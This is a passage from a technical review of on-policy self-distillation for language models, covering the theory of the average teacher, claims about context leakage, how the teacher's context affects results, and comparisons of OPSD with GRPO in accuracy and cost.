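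A student that wrote the same prefix did so without seeing the context, so the prefix contains no information about it. The weights stay at one half each, and the best student stays at 0.745. The same teachers and the same forward KL thus lead to two different students, depending on the source of the text. (If developers build the context from the student's own rollout, as with feedback on an attempt, the prefix and the context are related again.)

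On student rollouts, the leftover is constant only at a given prefix. The student's outputs determine the prefixes, and the contexts may disagree more after some prefixes than others, so a student could in principle lower its average loss by favoring prefixes where the contexts agree. Most implementations prevent this by treating the sampled prefixes as fixed when they compute the gradient. Wang and colleagues state their result under that convention.

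Without it, the steering becomes part of the optimum. When Di and colleagues minimise the reverse KL over complete answers, each token's geometric mean across the teachers is multiplied by a factor that increases with how well the teachers agree on everything that could follow. In their example, an expert teacher has 90% of the weight and chooses the correct first token with probability 0.99, while the other teacher guesses uniformly throughout. The expert's continuation is nearly certain after the correct token but random after the wrong one, so the teachers agree better after the wrong one. By Di and colleagues' formula, the best student prefers the wrong first token once answers reach 68 tokens.

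### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues use a small construction to show how little a good teacher can guarantee. An answer is a string of bits, and it passes if all the bits are equal. The student flips a fair coin for each bit. The teacher's context contains the student's completed attempt, and the teacher writes the last bit of that attempt at every position, so its answer always passes.

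When answers are two bits long, the student initially passes half the time. We call the hidden bit B and consider training the student on its own rollouts.

At the first position, B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The teacher gives the token "1" a probability of zero for one value of B and one for the other, so its average over B is one half. The student already gives the token a probability of one half.

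At the second position, the student has already written its first bit, say a 1. B is the student's second coin flip and is independent of the first, so the average teacher still gives "1" a probability of one half, and the student again has nothing to change. The loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, at both positions. All of it is mutual information, and the student still passes only half the time after perfect distillation. With ten-bit answers, it would pass once in 512 attempts, while its teacher would still never fail.

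Now let the teacher write the text, with B a fair coin flip as before. The first position is unchanged. At the second position, a prefix of 1 is possible only if B is 1, and in that case the teacher always writes another 1. The same holds for 0, so the average teacher gives the repeated bit a probability of one. A student that matches it picks its first bit at random and then repeats it, so it passes every time. The leftover is still 0.693 nats at the first position but zero at the second.

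Switching to the reverse KL on the student's rollouts would not help. If the teacher writes B with probability 0.99 at each position instead of with certainty, so that the logarithms stay finite, the geometric mean gives the answers 00, 01, 10 and 11 equal probability. The student then chooses each digit at random.

Something similar could happen with real solutions. Suppose half of the reference solutions to a problem use algebra and half use geometry. If the student trains on text from the teacher, it can learn to choose one method and keep to it. If it trains on its own text and has started with algebra, some teachers will favour switching to geometry, and the average will include their predictions. The effect is probably weaker than in the construction, because a language model also tends to continue with the method already in the text.

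A teacher's success rate therefore does not predict how much its student will improve. According to Feng and colleagues, the student benefits only from changes in the teacher's predictions that still point towards correct answers after averaging over contexts. Their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B fit this account. Adding the student's completed attempt to the teacher's context raised the student's average score on three mathematics competitions only from 42.8 to 43.4. When they also trained the teacher to use the attempt while staying close to the student, the score rose to 48.4. They did not measure the average teacher directly, so the gain may have other explanations.

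### The claim that the leftover leaks the context

In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from the same decomposition. They argue that the leftover term corrupts training and causes the student to leak the teacher's context.

They trained a Qwen3 model that handles images and text by on-policy self-distillation, giving the teacher a verified line of reasoning for each question. The trained model started to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. In one answer, it wrote that its calculation disagreed with this nonexistent solution and then rechecked its work. These references became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly and levelled off near its initial value, but it fell steadily in a comparison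 run in which a separate teacher saw the same input as the student.

Their explanation treats the context as random given the question, because the student can neither see the context nor derive it from the question. The training data contains only one reference per question, but they argue that the context is still uncertain to the student. The mutual information is then positive, and the loss has a floor. They write that the remaining loss keeps driving the optimiser "to absorb harmful noise into the model parameters".

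In more detail, the gradient for a single example is the sum of a useful part, which moves the student towards the average teacher, and a deviation specific to the context. Yang and colleagues prove that the deviation averages to zero over contexts. But as the student approaches the average teacher, the useful part shrinks and the deviation doesn't. They argue that the deviations then dominate and gradually push the weights to encode a link from each question to its reference.

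Other papers have adopted this conclusion. *CEPO* (2026) describes the leakage as irreducible regardless of implementation, and *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues proved the setting to be "fundamentally ill-posed". Yang and colleagues also use this conclusion to derive a "trilemma" for teachers that share weights with their students.

### Testing the claim

The decomposition is correct, but it does not support the claim about corruption. In exact expectation, the leftover term does not depend on the student's parameters, so its gradient is zero and it does not affect optimisation, however large it is. A model that learns to predict fair coin flips cannot get its loss below 0.693 nats, and this does not harm the model. Ordinary language modelling also has a loss floor, because no model can predict every next word. Yang and colleagues themselves call the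 expected gradient "benign".

Any link between the leftover term and the harm must come from something the exact expectation omits, which could be sampling noise, memorisation or limited data.

**Sampling noise.** In the example with the solution and the hint, the best student gives A a probability of 0.745. At that point, a training example with the solution pushes the logit for A up by 0.245 (times the step size), and an example with the hint pushes it down by the same amount. These pushes cancel on average, but each batch contains only a sample of the examples, so the student keeps moving around the optimum. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce this movement.

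The noise is real, but it is hard to see why it would be especially harmful here. Hard labels sampled from the same teachers are noisier. In the example, the target for A has a variance of 0.190 with hard labels and 0.060 with soft targets. If zero-mean noise were enough to make a model encode hidden contexts, the problem should be worse in ordinary fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues list no leakage risk for that method.

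Their settings also added avoidable noise. In the main experiments, they ran on-policy self-distillation at ten times the learning rate they used for their own method and the reinforcement learning baseline. They took this rate from the original implementation, which is fair as a replication, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the learning rate. They also copied the student's weights into the teacher every ten steps, so the teacher's predictions changed during training. A divergence that stays level is therefore weak evidence that the student had reached a fixed lower limit.

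**Memorising.** With only one reference per question, the question determines the context in the training set. A student that stores something about each reference could match the teacher on every training example and bring the loss to zero. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable student could infer information about the reference from the question, and note that their theorem concerns the cases where it does not.

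A student benefits from linking questions to references only if the links reduce the loss that remains after it matches the average teacher. If that remaining loss were irreducible on the training data, a student that encoded guesses about the context would do no better than one that only matched the average teacher.

A link from question to reference can be harmless. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a student that could produce the right reference for new questions would have learned to solve them. The link is harmful when it holds only for the training questions. Robert and Qader find the same distinction in older research on robots. A driving program with only a camera could learn from one that knew the exact layout of the scene, because it could work out the layout from the image. Researchers call it an "imitation gap" when the student cannot recover what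 the teacher knows.

Memorising also takes repetition, and the runs that showed leakage may not have repeated any questions. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues used batches of 256 and a dataset of about 123,000 questions. If the 100-step runs had the same settings, they covered at most 25,600 questions, about a fifth of the data, and a reference memorised from one question would not have helped with any later one.

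Even without repetition, a student can overfit to a limited set of questions and references. It can learn accidental patterns in the set and apply them to new questions where they don't hold. More questions, or several references for each, should reduce this. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that keeping contexts the same throughout training can encourage overfitting on small datasets.

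Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, come closest to testing this. They hide different parts of a single reference solution, run the teacher on each version and train the student on the average of the teacher's predictions. Averaging over more versions reduces the noise. On Qwen3-4B, plain on-policy self-distillation peaked early and then declined, while their method kept improving until training ended at step 250. That is the expected result if noise or dependence on a single reference caused the decline. But their method also gives the teacher less information and reduces the weight of unreliable tokens, so the experiment does not isolate either cause.

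Leakage can also arise independently of the leftover. Every teacher context in such an experiment contains a reference solution and instructions for using it, so any tendency to write "the reference solution says" is common to all the teachers and remains in their average. A student that matched the average teacher perfectly would sometimes write the phrase too and, without a solution in its prompt, would have to invent the solution's contents. The example from Yang and colleagues looks very much like this.

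Hossain and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They measured how much each part of the teacher's prompt contributed to the divergence between teacher and student. For Qwen3-1.7B, a difference in the thinking-mode template accounted for 55% and the block that introduces the reference for another 15%. The content of the reference accounted for the remaining 30%, and for only 17% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The shares depend somewhat on the order in which the researchers added the parts, but they suggest that much of what the student learns is common to all contexts, so the student can match it without knowing the particular reference.

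Yang and colleagues tested two variants of the loss. One kept only the teacher's most likely token as the target, and leakage got worse. The other used only the student's most likely token, and leakage was lowest, though it still increased. They take this as confirmation that leakage occurs whenever the context influences the direction of the gradient. But both variants also change the average target, so we can't tell from these tests whether the zero-mean deviations are responsible. A more informative test would keep the average target fixed and vary only the noise, for example by changing the batch size or averaging over several references per question.

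The harm also varies between studies. In Yang and colleagues' main results, on-policy self-distillation still scored above the untrained model on all five benchmarks, by one percentage point on average. *CEPO* reports that the method scored below the untrained model on four of five. A floor that follows from the objective alone would not explain this difference.

### Same probabilities, different computation

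The loss compares the student's output probabilities with the teacher's at the prefixes that come up in training, so even a student that reaches the lowest possible loss has been constrained only in those probabilities. The loss has no term for how the network computes them.

Suppose a student learns to say whether a number is prime, from a teacher whose context lists the number's factors. All the training questions are about numbers below 100. At least three kinds of student would answer every one of them correctly:

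- one that has stored the answer for each number
- one that checks whether the number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 (and is not one of these itself)
- one that tries every possible divisor up to the square root.

If the three students express the same confidence, their losses are identical, whichever direction of the KL the developers choose and whatever the source of the text. Their answers differ on 143, which is 11 × 13. The student with stored answers has none for 143, the one that checks four divisors calls it prime, and only the one with the general method gets it right. Which of the three emerges from training depends on the network, the optimiser and the data.

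Copying the teacher's internal computation would not be enough either. With "91 = 7 × 13" in its context, the teacher can read the factors instead of computing them. The student doesn't have that line, so it must produce the same probabilities some other way, and the teacher's predictions don't indicate which.

Scoring a written explanation as well as the answer adds constraints. A student that must write the factors before its verdict can't rely on a stored "No" alone, but it could have stored the factors too. The loss also doesn't directly constrain how the student continues from prefixes that never occur in training. If every scored explanation of 91 begins with a correct factorisation, two students can have the same loss even if, after writing "91 = 7 × 12", one would correct the mistake and the other wouldn't.

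## Choosing what the teacher sees

A context that helps the teacher may do little for the student, so it matters which kind developers choose. The table gives an invented example of each kind of context for a problem from *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The problem is to put 2^3009, 3^2006 and 5^1003 in order of size.

| Context | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 5^1003 < 2^3009 < 3^2006 |
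| Hint or plan | Give all three powers the same exponent, then compare the bases. |
| Polished solution | 2^3009 = 8^1003 and 3^2006 = 9^1003. Since 5 < 8 < 9, the order is 5^1003 < 2^3009 < 3^2006. |
| Full reasoning trace | Three different exponents. Maybe logarithms? Wait, 3009 is 3 × 1003 and 2006 is 2 × 1003, so I can rewrite them... |
| Rubric | The answer should use a common exponent, compare the bases correctly and give the complete order. |
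| Feedback on the student's attempt | You correctly rewrote 2^3009 as 8^1003. But 3^2006 is 9^1003, not 6^1003. |

A rubric can also consist of general principles, like the constitutions that developers use in safety training.

In several recent experiments, showing the teacher the full solution or the trace worked little better than showing it a short hint, the bare answer or no added text, even though the full solution and the trace provide the most information.

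### AMPLE-MATH: six views of the same answer

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, built the AMPLE-MATH dataset to measure how much the context contributes. It has 5,319 math problems, each with six "views" for the teacher that end with the same verified answer but differ in the reasoning before it. A language model wrote three of the views by condensing the full trace and also checked them, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

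The main experiments use Qwen3-1.7B, which can write out long reasoning before its answer (thinking enabled) or respond directly (thinking disabled). The teacher, a frozen copy with thinking enabled, scores the student's direct responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained student with thinking enabled on 384 new problems, where the untrained model scored 80.2%.

They also trained two kinds of control. In one, the teacher saw only the problem. In the other, it saw the answer to a different problem instead of the correct answer. The table shows the gains after 100 training steps.

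| Teacher's context | Average length (tokens) | Training runs | Gain over untrained model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Wrong answer | 13 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Answer only | 13 | 4 | 2.41 |
| Gist | 76 | 1 | 2.15 |
| Key points | 284 | 1 | 2.80 |
| Clean solution | 526 | 3 | 3.10 |
| Summary | 841 | 1 | 2.54 |
| Full trace | 4,916 | 4 | 2.38 |

Much of the gain appears without any reference. The clean solution did best, beating no reference by 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41). But comparing six views makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance, and the advantage is not statistically significant after a standard correction for this (in the version of the test with one run per view, the p-value rises from 0.024 to 0.15). The data are therefore consistent with either a small benefit or none.

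Showing the teacher the right answer made no detectable difference by itself, since students did about as well when the teacher saw a wrong one. The content of a whole solution may matter more. In one run, replacing the clean solution with another problem's solution of similar length lowered accuracy by 1.95 points, to about the level of training with no reference. Replacing the key points in the same way lowered accuracy by 2.15 points.

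On 90 problems from three competitions, no view reliably beat the control without a reference. The full trace scored 1.78 points lower than the control, but that difference was also not statistically significant after correction.

The clearest evidence that a reference can help comes from SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. After 50 steps, students whose teacher saw the full trace scored 2.0 points higher than students whose teacher saw only the problem (interval 0.82 to 3.17). By step 100, both groups scored below the untrained model, by 2.2 points with the trace and 5.3 without it. By then the trace was limiting the damage from further training, which a developer could also have limited by stopping earlier.

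The best context also depends on how developers will use the student. When Zhang and colleagues disabled thinking in the test, the SmolLM3 students trained with the full trace scored 10.6 points lower at step 50 than those trained without a reference. The Qwen students showed a similar gap at step 100. Part of the gap comes from length, because the Qwen students trained without a reference wrote longer direct responses. When the researchers graded only the first 4,096 tokens, the students trained with the full trace scored higher.

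### How a teacher with no extra text can teach

In the AMPLE-MATH control, the teacher has the student's weights and sees the same question, but a marker in the prompt turns thinking on for one and off for the other. The marker acts as a fixed context whose effect the student can learn to match, so the teacher still has something to teach.

Suppose the student has written two lines of working and is about to state an answer. With thinking enabled, the same model might give more probability to a third line of working. Training moves the student towards that prediction. Both modes use the same weights, so training can also change how the student reasons when thinking is enabled.

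Zhang and colleagues propose that this gives the student better access to reasoning the model can already do. Their evidence is indirect. The largest gains came on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but answered correctly 62% of the time with thinking enabled. Students trained without a reference gained 4.0 points on those problems, and those trained with the clean solution gained 7.0.

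*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows the effect more clearly. Shrestha and Tessier trained Qwen3-8B with a thinking-enabled teacher and tested it with thinking disabled. Its average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 19.3 to 50.5 when the teacher saw no reference, and to 49.9 when the teacher saw the correct solution. The untrained model scores 62.5 on the same competitions with thinking enabled, so the difference in mode alone was enough for distillation to close about 70% of the gap between the two modes.

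In the same comparison, the reference did help some models, adding about 12 points for Qwen3-4B and 6 for Qwen3-1.7B. But when the researchers trained on science problems instead, it gave Qwen3-4B no advantage and made the smallest model worse on all three science tests. They did only one training run per condition, so some of this variation may be chance.

### Long rollouts turn the gains into losses

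Zhang and colleagues then had the student write long responses with thinking enabled during training, instead of short direct ones. They kept the problems, references and tests the same. The table shows accuracy at step 50. The Qwen figures are averages over students trained with the bare answer, the clean solution and the full trace.

| Student's responses in training | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | SmolLM3-3B, full trace (%) |
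|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 80.21 | 82.16 |
| Short, direct | 83.55 | 84.83 |
| Long, thinking enabled | 75.95 | 77.99 |

The same references that accompanied gains of about three points now accompanied losses of about four. But the experiment does not show which feature of the long responses was responsible, because at least three things changed together:

- the student's mode
- the length of its responses, with a limit of 20,764 tokens for Qwen instead of 1,024
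- the share of each response that the loss covered, since it still used only the first 1,024 tokens.

The switch also put both copies in the same mode, so at the start of training only the reference made the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. Losing the mode difference might explain why the benefit disappeared, but not why the students became worse than the untrained model.

The researchers separately tested whether the share of the response covered by the loss mattered. One version extended the loss to the first 4,096 tokens, and another spread four blocks of 256 tokens across the response. At matched training steps, neither had a clear advantage over the original. Both had initially appeared about four points better, but most of that difference came from stopping at step 25 instead of step 50. The narrow loss window is therefore an unlikely explanation, though one run per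 version isn't enough to rule it out.

### Solutions to other problems

A reference can help even when it solves a different problem from the student's, and it sometimes helps more than the correct solution. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, 2026) gave the teacher a worked example from a different problem and told it that the example was not a hint. Qwen3-8B averaged 20.4 on three competitions before training, 31.1 after training with the correct solutions, and 41.4 after training with the examples from different problems. Shrestha and Tessier also found that mismatched solutions beat correct ones on competition problems when thinking was disabled for both copies of the model.

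A worked example can change how the teacher writes, such as its notation, level of detail or when it stops, without revealing anything about the current problem. The kind of example matters. When Ichihara and colleagues used physics problems as examples instead, accuracy fell sharply and many responses repeated themselves without ending.

These results seem to conflict with the two-point loss from mismatched references in AMPLE-MATH. One difference is whether the teacher had thinking enabled. The large advantages for mismatched solutions come from runs with thinking disabled for both copies. In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues enabled thinking for the teacher, and the two kinds of reference gave similar results.

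The runs with matched modes are also questionable. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with no context and with thinking disabled for both teacher and student, its score on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, dropped from 23.2% to 1.2%. With the same weights, question and mode, the teacher and student should start with identical predictions, so the loss should be zero and the student should hardly change. Something other than the teacher's knowledge must have caused the drop.

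The form of the loss is one possible explanation. Several of these studies cap each token's contribution to the forward KL, and Tian and colleagues point out that the result is no longer an exact KL divergence. In the earlier example with the number 91, the teacher gives "No" a higher probability than the student does, and that token contributes 0.529. A cap of 0.05 holds the contribution at 0.05, so this term no longer pushes the student to raise the probability of "No". "Yes" and "Perhaps" have negative contributions, which the cap doesn't change, so the student can lower the loss by raising the probability of both at the expense of "No", which moves it away from the teacher.

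The same happens to any token whose probability is at least 0.05 higher under the teacher than under the student. Students trained with caps of this size still improved, so the problem does not always prevent learning. But for teachers with thinking disabled, Shrestha and Tessier used a cap of 10⁻⁷. If it works in the same way, it affects almost every token that the teacher favours more than the student does. Their students' predictions became much more concentrated whichever reference the teacher saw, as we would expect from such a loss. Until someone repeats these runs without the cap, the success of mismatched solutions is weak evidence about what a student learns from the teacher's context.

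### Solutions, strategies and categories

Tian and colleagues varied how much of a solution the teacher sees. For each of 29,434 problems, a large model turned the reference solution into three shorter contexts that leave out the answer: a strategy, a framing and a category. For the problem about powers, the strategy names the rule for rewriting the exponents. The framing is only a suggestion to put the numbers into a common form, and the category is ordering exponential terms. The table shows average scores on three competitions, with thinking enabled both for the teacher and during the test.

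| Teacher's context | Average length (tokens) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 35.93 | 60.28 | 62.13 |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.89 | 63.43 | 66.67 |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.83 | 64.07 | 68.24 |
| Framing | 25 | 42.78 | 64.81 | 66.85 |
| Category | 18 | 43.61 | 64.63 | 67.22 |
| Answer only | 7 | 42.13 | 63.61 | 66.76 |

These scores are the best of eight checkpoints, chosen separately for each competition, so they overstate how well a single model would do. The researchers also repeated the full solution, framing and category runs with three random seeds and averaged the scores over all checkpoints. The framing and category runs then beat the full solution runs by about one point with the 4-billion-parameter model and about half a point with the 8-billion-parameter model. With the smallest model, the full solution runs were slightly ahead.

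The differences are small but fairly consistent at the two larger sizes. The student may not have learned anything from the short contexts, however. A category such as "ordering exponential terms" adds almost no information that a model couldn't get from the problem. If a category works as well as a complete solution, perhaps neither adds much to what the student learns from the thinking-enabled teacher. Tian and colleagues did not train students with an uninformative or empty context, which would have tested this.

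Other results on hints vary. Shrestha and Tessier found that Qwen3-8B scored 31.1% on AIME 2024 when its teacher saw abstract hints, 61.1% when it saw full solutions, and 66.7% when it saw only the answers. But these runs disabled the teacher's thinking and used the very low cap on the loss. *PreSO* (2026) favours short hints because extra detail may make training less stable. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) replaces the complete trace with an outline of the problem-solving steps.

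Detailed contexts did better in a study of agents, which are models that act over many turns. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* compares 16 contexts on household tasks in a text-based simulation, tasks in simulated apps, and customer service. Records of successful attempts usually worked better than summaries or checklists of task requirements, and the checklists were the contexts most like a rubric. Including the agent's observations in the records helped the models that respond directly. For the model with thinking enabled, adding the teacher's reasoning to the records lowered performance on two of the tasks. A context rich in reasoning can also make a student less likely to reconsider its work.

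The same study tried to predict before training which contexts would help. The context's effect on the teacher's success was an unreliable predictor. In the household simulation, for example, the teacher could copy the final action from a successful attempt without carrying out the earlier ones. A better predictor was whether the context lowered the probability of the student's tokens more at the student's mistakes than at comparable steps. This measure correlated positively with student performance in all nine combinations of model and task, but the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.94.

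### Feedback on the student's own attempt

Showing the teacher a critique of the student's response can focus its corrections on the mistakes. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* gives an example in which a model has written a program with a single equals sign where it needs two. Adding a comment about the syntax error to the model's context lowers the probability it gives to the tokens around the mistake and barely changes the probabilities of most other tokens.

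In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) tested this idea on difficult mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B as the student. A frozen 32-billion-parameter critic reads the student's attempt and the reference solution. It copies the correct steps word for word, replaces the first wrong step and continues from there in the student's notation. The teacher sees this critique instead of the reference solution. They also trained a model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a response only for a correct final answer.

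| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy of majority answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the correct answer (GRPO) | 19.72 | 26.67 |
| Reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83 | 56.67 |

Average accuracy was 5.27 points higher when the teacher saw the critique than when it saw the reference solution, but the test had only 30 problems, so the gap is about one and a half problems. The training set had 282 problems, and the researchers used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint for each measure. They didn't report uncertainty intervals or test a control without a context. The critique also contains reasoning from a much larger model, which had to read every attempt. The reference solutions come from a strong model too, but developers can reuse them.

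Kara and Ersoy explain the advantage by looking at individual tokens. In their sample responses, the reference solution lowered the probability of nearly all the student's tokens, even in a correct answer, because the reference worded the argument differently. The critique raised the probability of correct steps and lowered it sharply around errors.

The wording of the critique mattered. If the critique said a step was correct without quoting it, the teacher still lowered the probability of the correct tokens. If it quoted a wrong step in full and then corrected it, the teacher tended to copy the mistake. The best version quoted the student's work up to, but not including, the error.

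Averaging the teacher's predictions over the student's attempts helps to explain why this works. Suppose the student gets a step right in 60% of its attempts and wrong in 40%. If the critique always quotes the student, and the teacher copies the quotation, then the teacher's predictions at the start of that step also average 60% right and 40% wrong, so the student has nothing to learn from them. If the critique quotes correct steps but replaces wrong ones, the teacher predicts the right step whether or not the student got it right, and the average moves towards 100%. The higher probabilities on correct steps are therefore not enough by themselves to show that the student is learning, because the useful signal comes from treating right and wrong steps differently.

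### Can the student reconstruct the context?

The mathematics of the average teacher suggests that a context is safe to distil if the student could reconstruct it from what it sees. Robert and Qader come close to this rule when they ask how much of the teacher's information remains learnable at each token.

The rule guards against the imitation gap described earlier. If a customer asks when a parcel will arrive and only the teacher sees the delivery date, the student may learn to state a date confidently instead of learning to look it up.

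In mathematics the rule excludes very little, because the answer and the solution both follow from the problem. A stricter reading would ask whether this particular student could find the solution. Weaker students should then do better with less detailed contexts. If anything, Tian and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where the smallest model did best with the full solution.

The context also doesn't have to be one that the student could reconstruct. In the AMPLE-MATH control, the student could not guess which wrong answer its teacher had seen, yet training still raised accuracy by 1.67 points. When a detail varies unpredictably between questions, its effects can largely average out. Contexts that follow from the question are not always safe either, since the same solutions and traces led to losses when the student trained on long responses.

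For agents, the rule should also take into account what the student can find out by acting. A record of a successful attempt may show the teacher that the keys are in a drawer. The student doesn't know this at the start, but it can open the drawer and look. The danger is greater if the keys could be anywhere in the room and the teacher rewards going straight to the drawer.

The rule therefore gives developers a reason to leave out facts that the student has no way to obtain, but they still have to test the contexts that follow the rule.

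### Controls to run

A student can score higher than the untrained model even if the context didn't help. To test whether it did, developers can train a few more students with the same questions, loss, number of steps and modes, but change the teacher's context.

| Control | If the student does equally well |
|---|---|
| No context | The gain came from distillation itself, for example from a difference in mode. |
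| Wrong answer, or a solution to another problem | The gain did not depend on correct information about the question. |
| Correct answer only | The explanation added nothing detectable. |

The most important control gives the teacher no extra context, and it also tests the training code. If the teacher and student use the same mode and prompt, the student should stay close to the untrained model. A large change in either direction points to a problem with the loss or its implementation.

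The wrong or irrelevant context should match the real one in length, format and position in the prompt. Testing more than one kind helps, because a wrong answer can mislead the teacher, while an unrelated solution may still provide a useful example of style. KALE's irrelevant and contrastive rationales differ in a similar way. Developers should also record whether the prompt labels the text as unrelated.

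The answer-only control should present the answer in the same format as at the end of the full solution. Otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of a different prompt format.

Students trained with different teacher contexts often score within one or two points of each other, so developers need several training runs for each context. They should compare students at the same training step, or choose checkpoints using problems that aren't in the test, and test the students in the mode people will use.

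## Choosing whose text is scored

The text on which training compares the teacher and the student can come from three sources.

| Source of the text | Example | When developers need new text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus | The web text and Stack Exchange answers that Askell and colleagues used | Never |
| Teacher, with the context | The sums that Snell and colleagues' teacher answered after writing a scratchpad | Once, before training |
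| Student, without the context | On-policy self-distillation | At every training step |

With a frozen teacher, developers can compute its predictions on the first two kinds of text once and store them. On-policy text takes more compute because the student's writing changes as its weights change, so developers have to generate and score new text throughout training. The advantage is that this text contains the student's own mistakes.

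### Exposure bias

Suppose the student has to work out 17 × 24, and the teacher's context contains the correct working. The teacher writes "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408." In off-policy training, the student predicts each token of this text after a correct prefix. When it later answers alone, it may write "17 × 4 = 78". The training text contained no mistakes like this, and the next step was always to add the two products, so the student will probably add 340 and 78 and answer 418.

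This mismatch between the prefixes seen in training and those seen in use is called exposure bias. It matters more in long answers. If a student makes a mistake in 1% of steps and never recovers, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps correctly. If it corrected half of its mistakes, it would have a 61% chance of getting through with none left uncorrected.

In on-policy training, a student that is still learning may write "17 × 4 = 78". A teacher that has the correct working may then give a high probability to "Wait" or some other correction. But language models also tend to continue a text as if what came before were correct, so the teacher may instead add 340 and 78 without correcting the error.

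### On-policy self-distillation, step by step

The best-known method of this kind is on-policy self-distillation, or OPSD, from Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. It needs a set of problems with worked solutions, and each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw 32 problems with their solutions.
2. Have the student write one response to each problem, of at most 1,024 tokens, with only the problem in its prompt.
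3. Give the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. Then append the student's response and run the teacher over all of it once.
4. Compute the loss, using the forward KL with a cap on each token's contribution.
5. Update the student's weights, discard the responses and start again with new problems.

The student had to write the 1,024 tokens one after another, but the teacher only scores them, so it can process them all in parallel. Many responses will stop before they reach an answer, but the teacher can score an unfinished response just as well as a complete one.

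### Results against GRPO and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues compared OPSD with GRPO, which needs complete answers. For each problem, their GRPO runs sampled eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens and marked each one right or wrong. Every token in an answer then gets the same credit, which is the answer's mark minus the average of the eight marks, divided by their standard deviation. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Within 100 steps, this happened in more than half of the GRPO batches.

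The table shows average scores on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Zhao and colleagues write that OPSD matches or exceeds GRPO in every setting, but this depends on the choice of checkpoint. The "best" columns report the highest score across checkpoints, chosen separately for each competition. At step 100, OPSD scored well above GRPO's best with the smallest model and slightly below it with the other two. This comparison favors GRPO, because it uses the best checkpoints only for GRPO. But even with the best checkpoints for both, GRPO scored higher on one competition with the largest model, by 46.7 to 45.8.

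Zhao and colleagues also describe the fine-tuned models as a form of off-policy distillation. These models learned from hard labels on a stronger model's concise solutions, and their answers became shorter. OPSD differs from this baseline in whose text it trains on, its soft targets and how it uses the solution, so its lead over the baseline doesn't show how much training on the student's own text contributed.

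*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) independently repeated the original setup, in which only the teacher has thinking enabled, and reported less favourable results. Averaged over the same three models, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. It still reached 55.4% when the teacher saw no solution, so most of the gain came from the difference in mode between teacher and student, as in AMPLE-MATH. When both had thinking enabled, accuracy fell to 50.7%.

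The result also depended on the starting model. Applying OPSD to a 4-billion-parameter base model that had just been fine-tuned on reasoning reduced its score from 34.7% to 2.0%. Learning from its own text evidently did not prevent this drop.

### Cost per token, per step and per run

For each problem, OPSD generates at most 1,024 tokens and GRPO up to 128,000, or 125 times as many. This does not make an OPSD step faster when both methods use the same number of rollouts. Li, Hong and Lan (2026) timed both with eight rollouts per problem in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, and *RLCSD* (2026) reports a similar comparison. Li, Xue and colleagues measured whole runs of 50 steps on mathematics.

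| Measurement | OPSD | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One step, Qwen3-8B, timed by Li, Hong and Lan | 20.6 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| One step, Qwen3-4B, from *RLCSD* | 1,036 seconds | 759 seconds |
| 50 steps, Qwen3-1.7B, measured by Li, Xue and colleagues | 0.66 GPU-hours | 114 GPU-hours |
| 50 steps, Qwen3-8B, measured by Li, Xue and colleagues | 2.18 GPU-hours | 280 GPU-hours |

In the *RLCSD* timings, the teacher's pass took less than 10 seconds, and OPSD spent less time than GRPO generating rollouts. The extra time must have gone into the rest of the step, probably computing the loss and its gradient over the whole vocabulary. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports only a small overhead for a related method that compares just the most likely tokens.

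The large savings in the last two rows come from short rollouts, but they also depend on how long each method trains and how well the resulting model performs. In those runs, the smallest model improved from 34.0% to 38.0% with OPSD and 37.1% with GRPO. The largest got worse with both methods, falling from 64.1% to 60.8% with OPSD and 63.4% with GRPO. The timings in *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) imply that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, 500 steps of GRPO took about nine times as long as 100 steps of OPSD.

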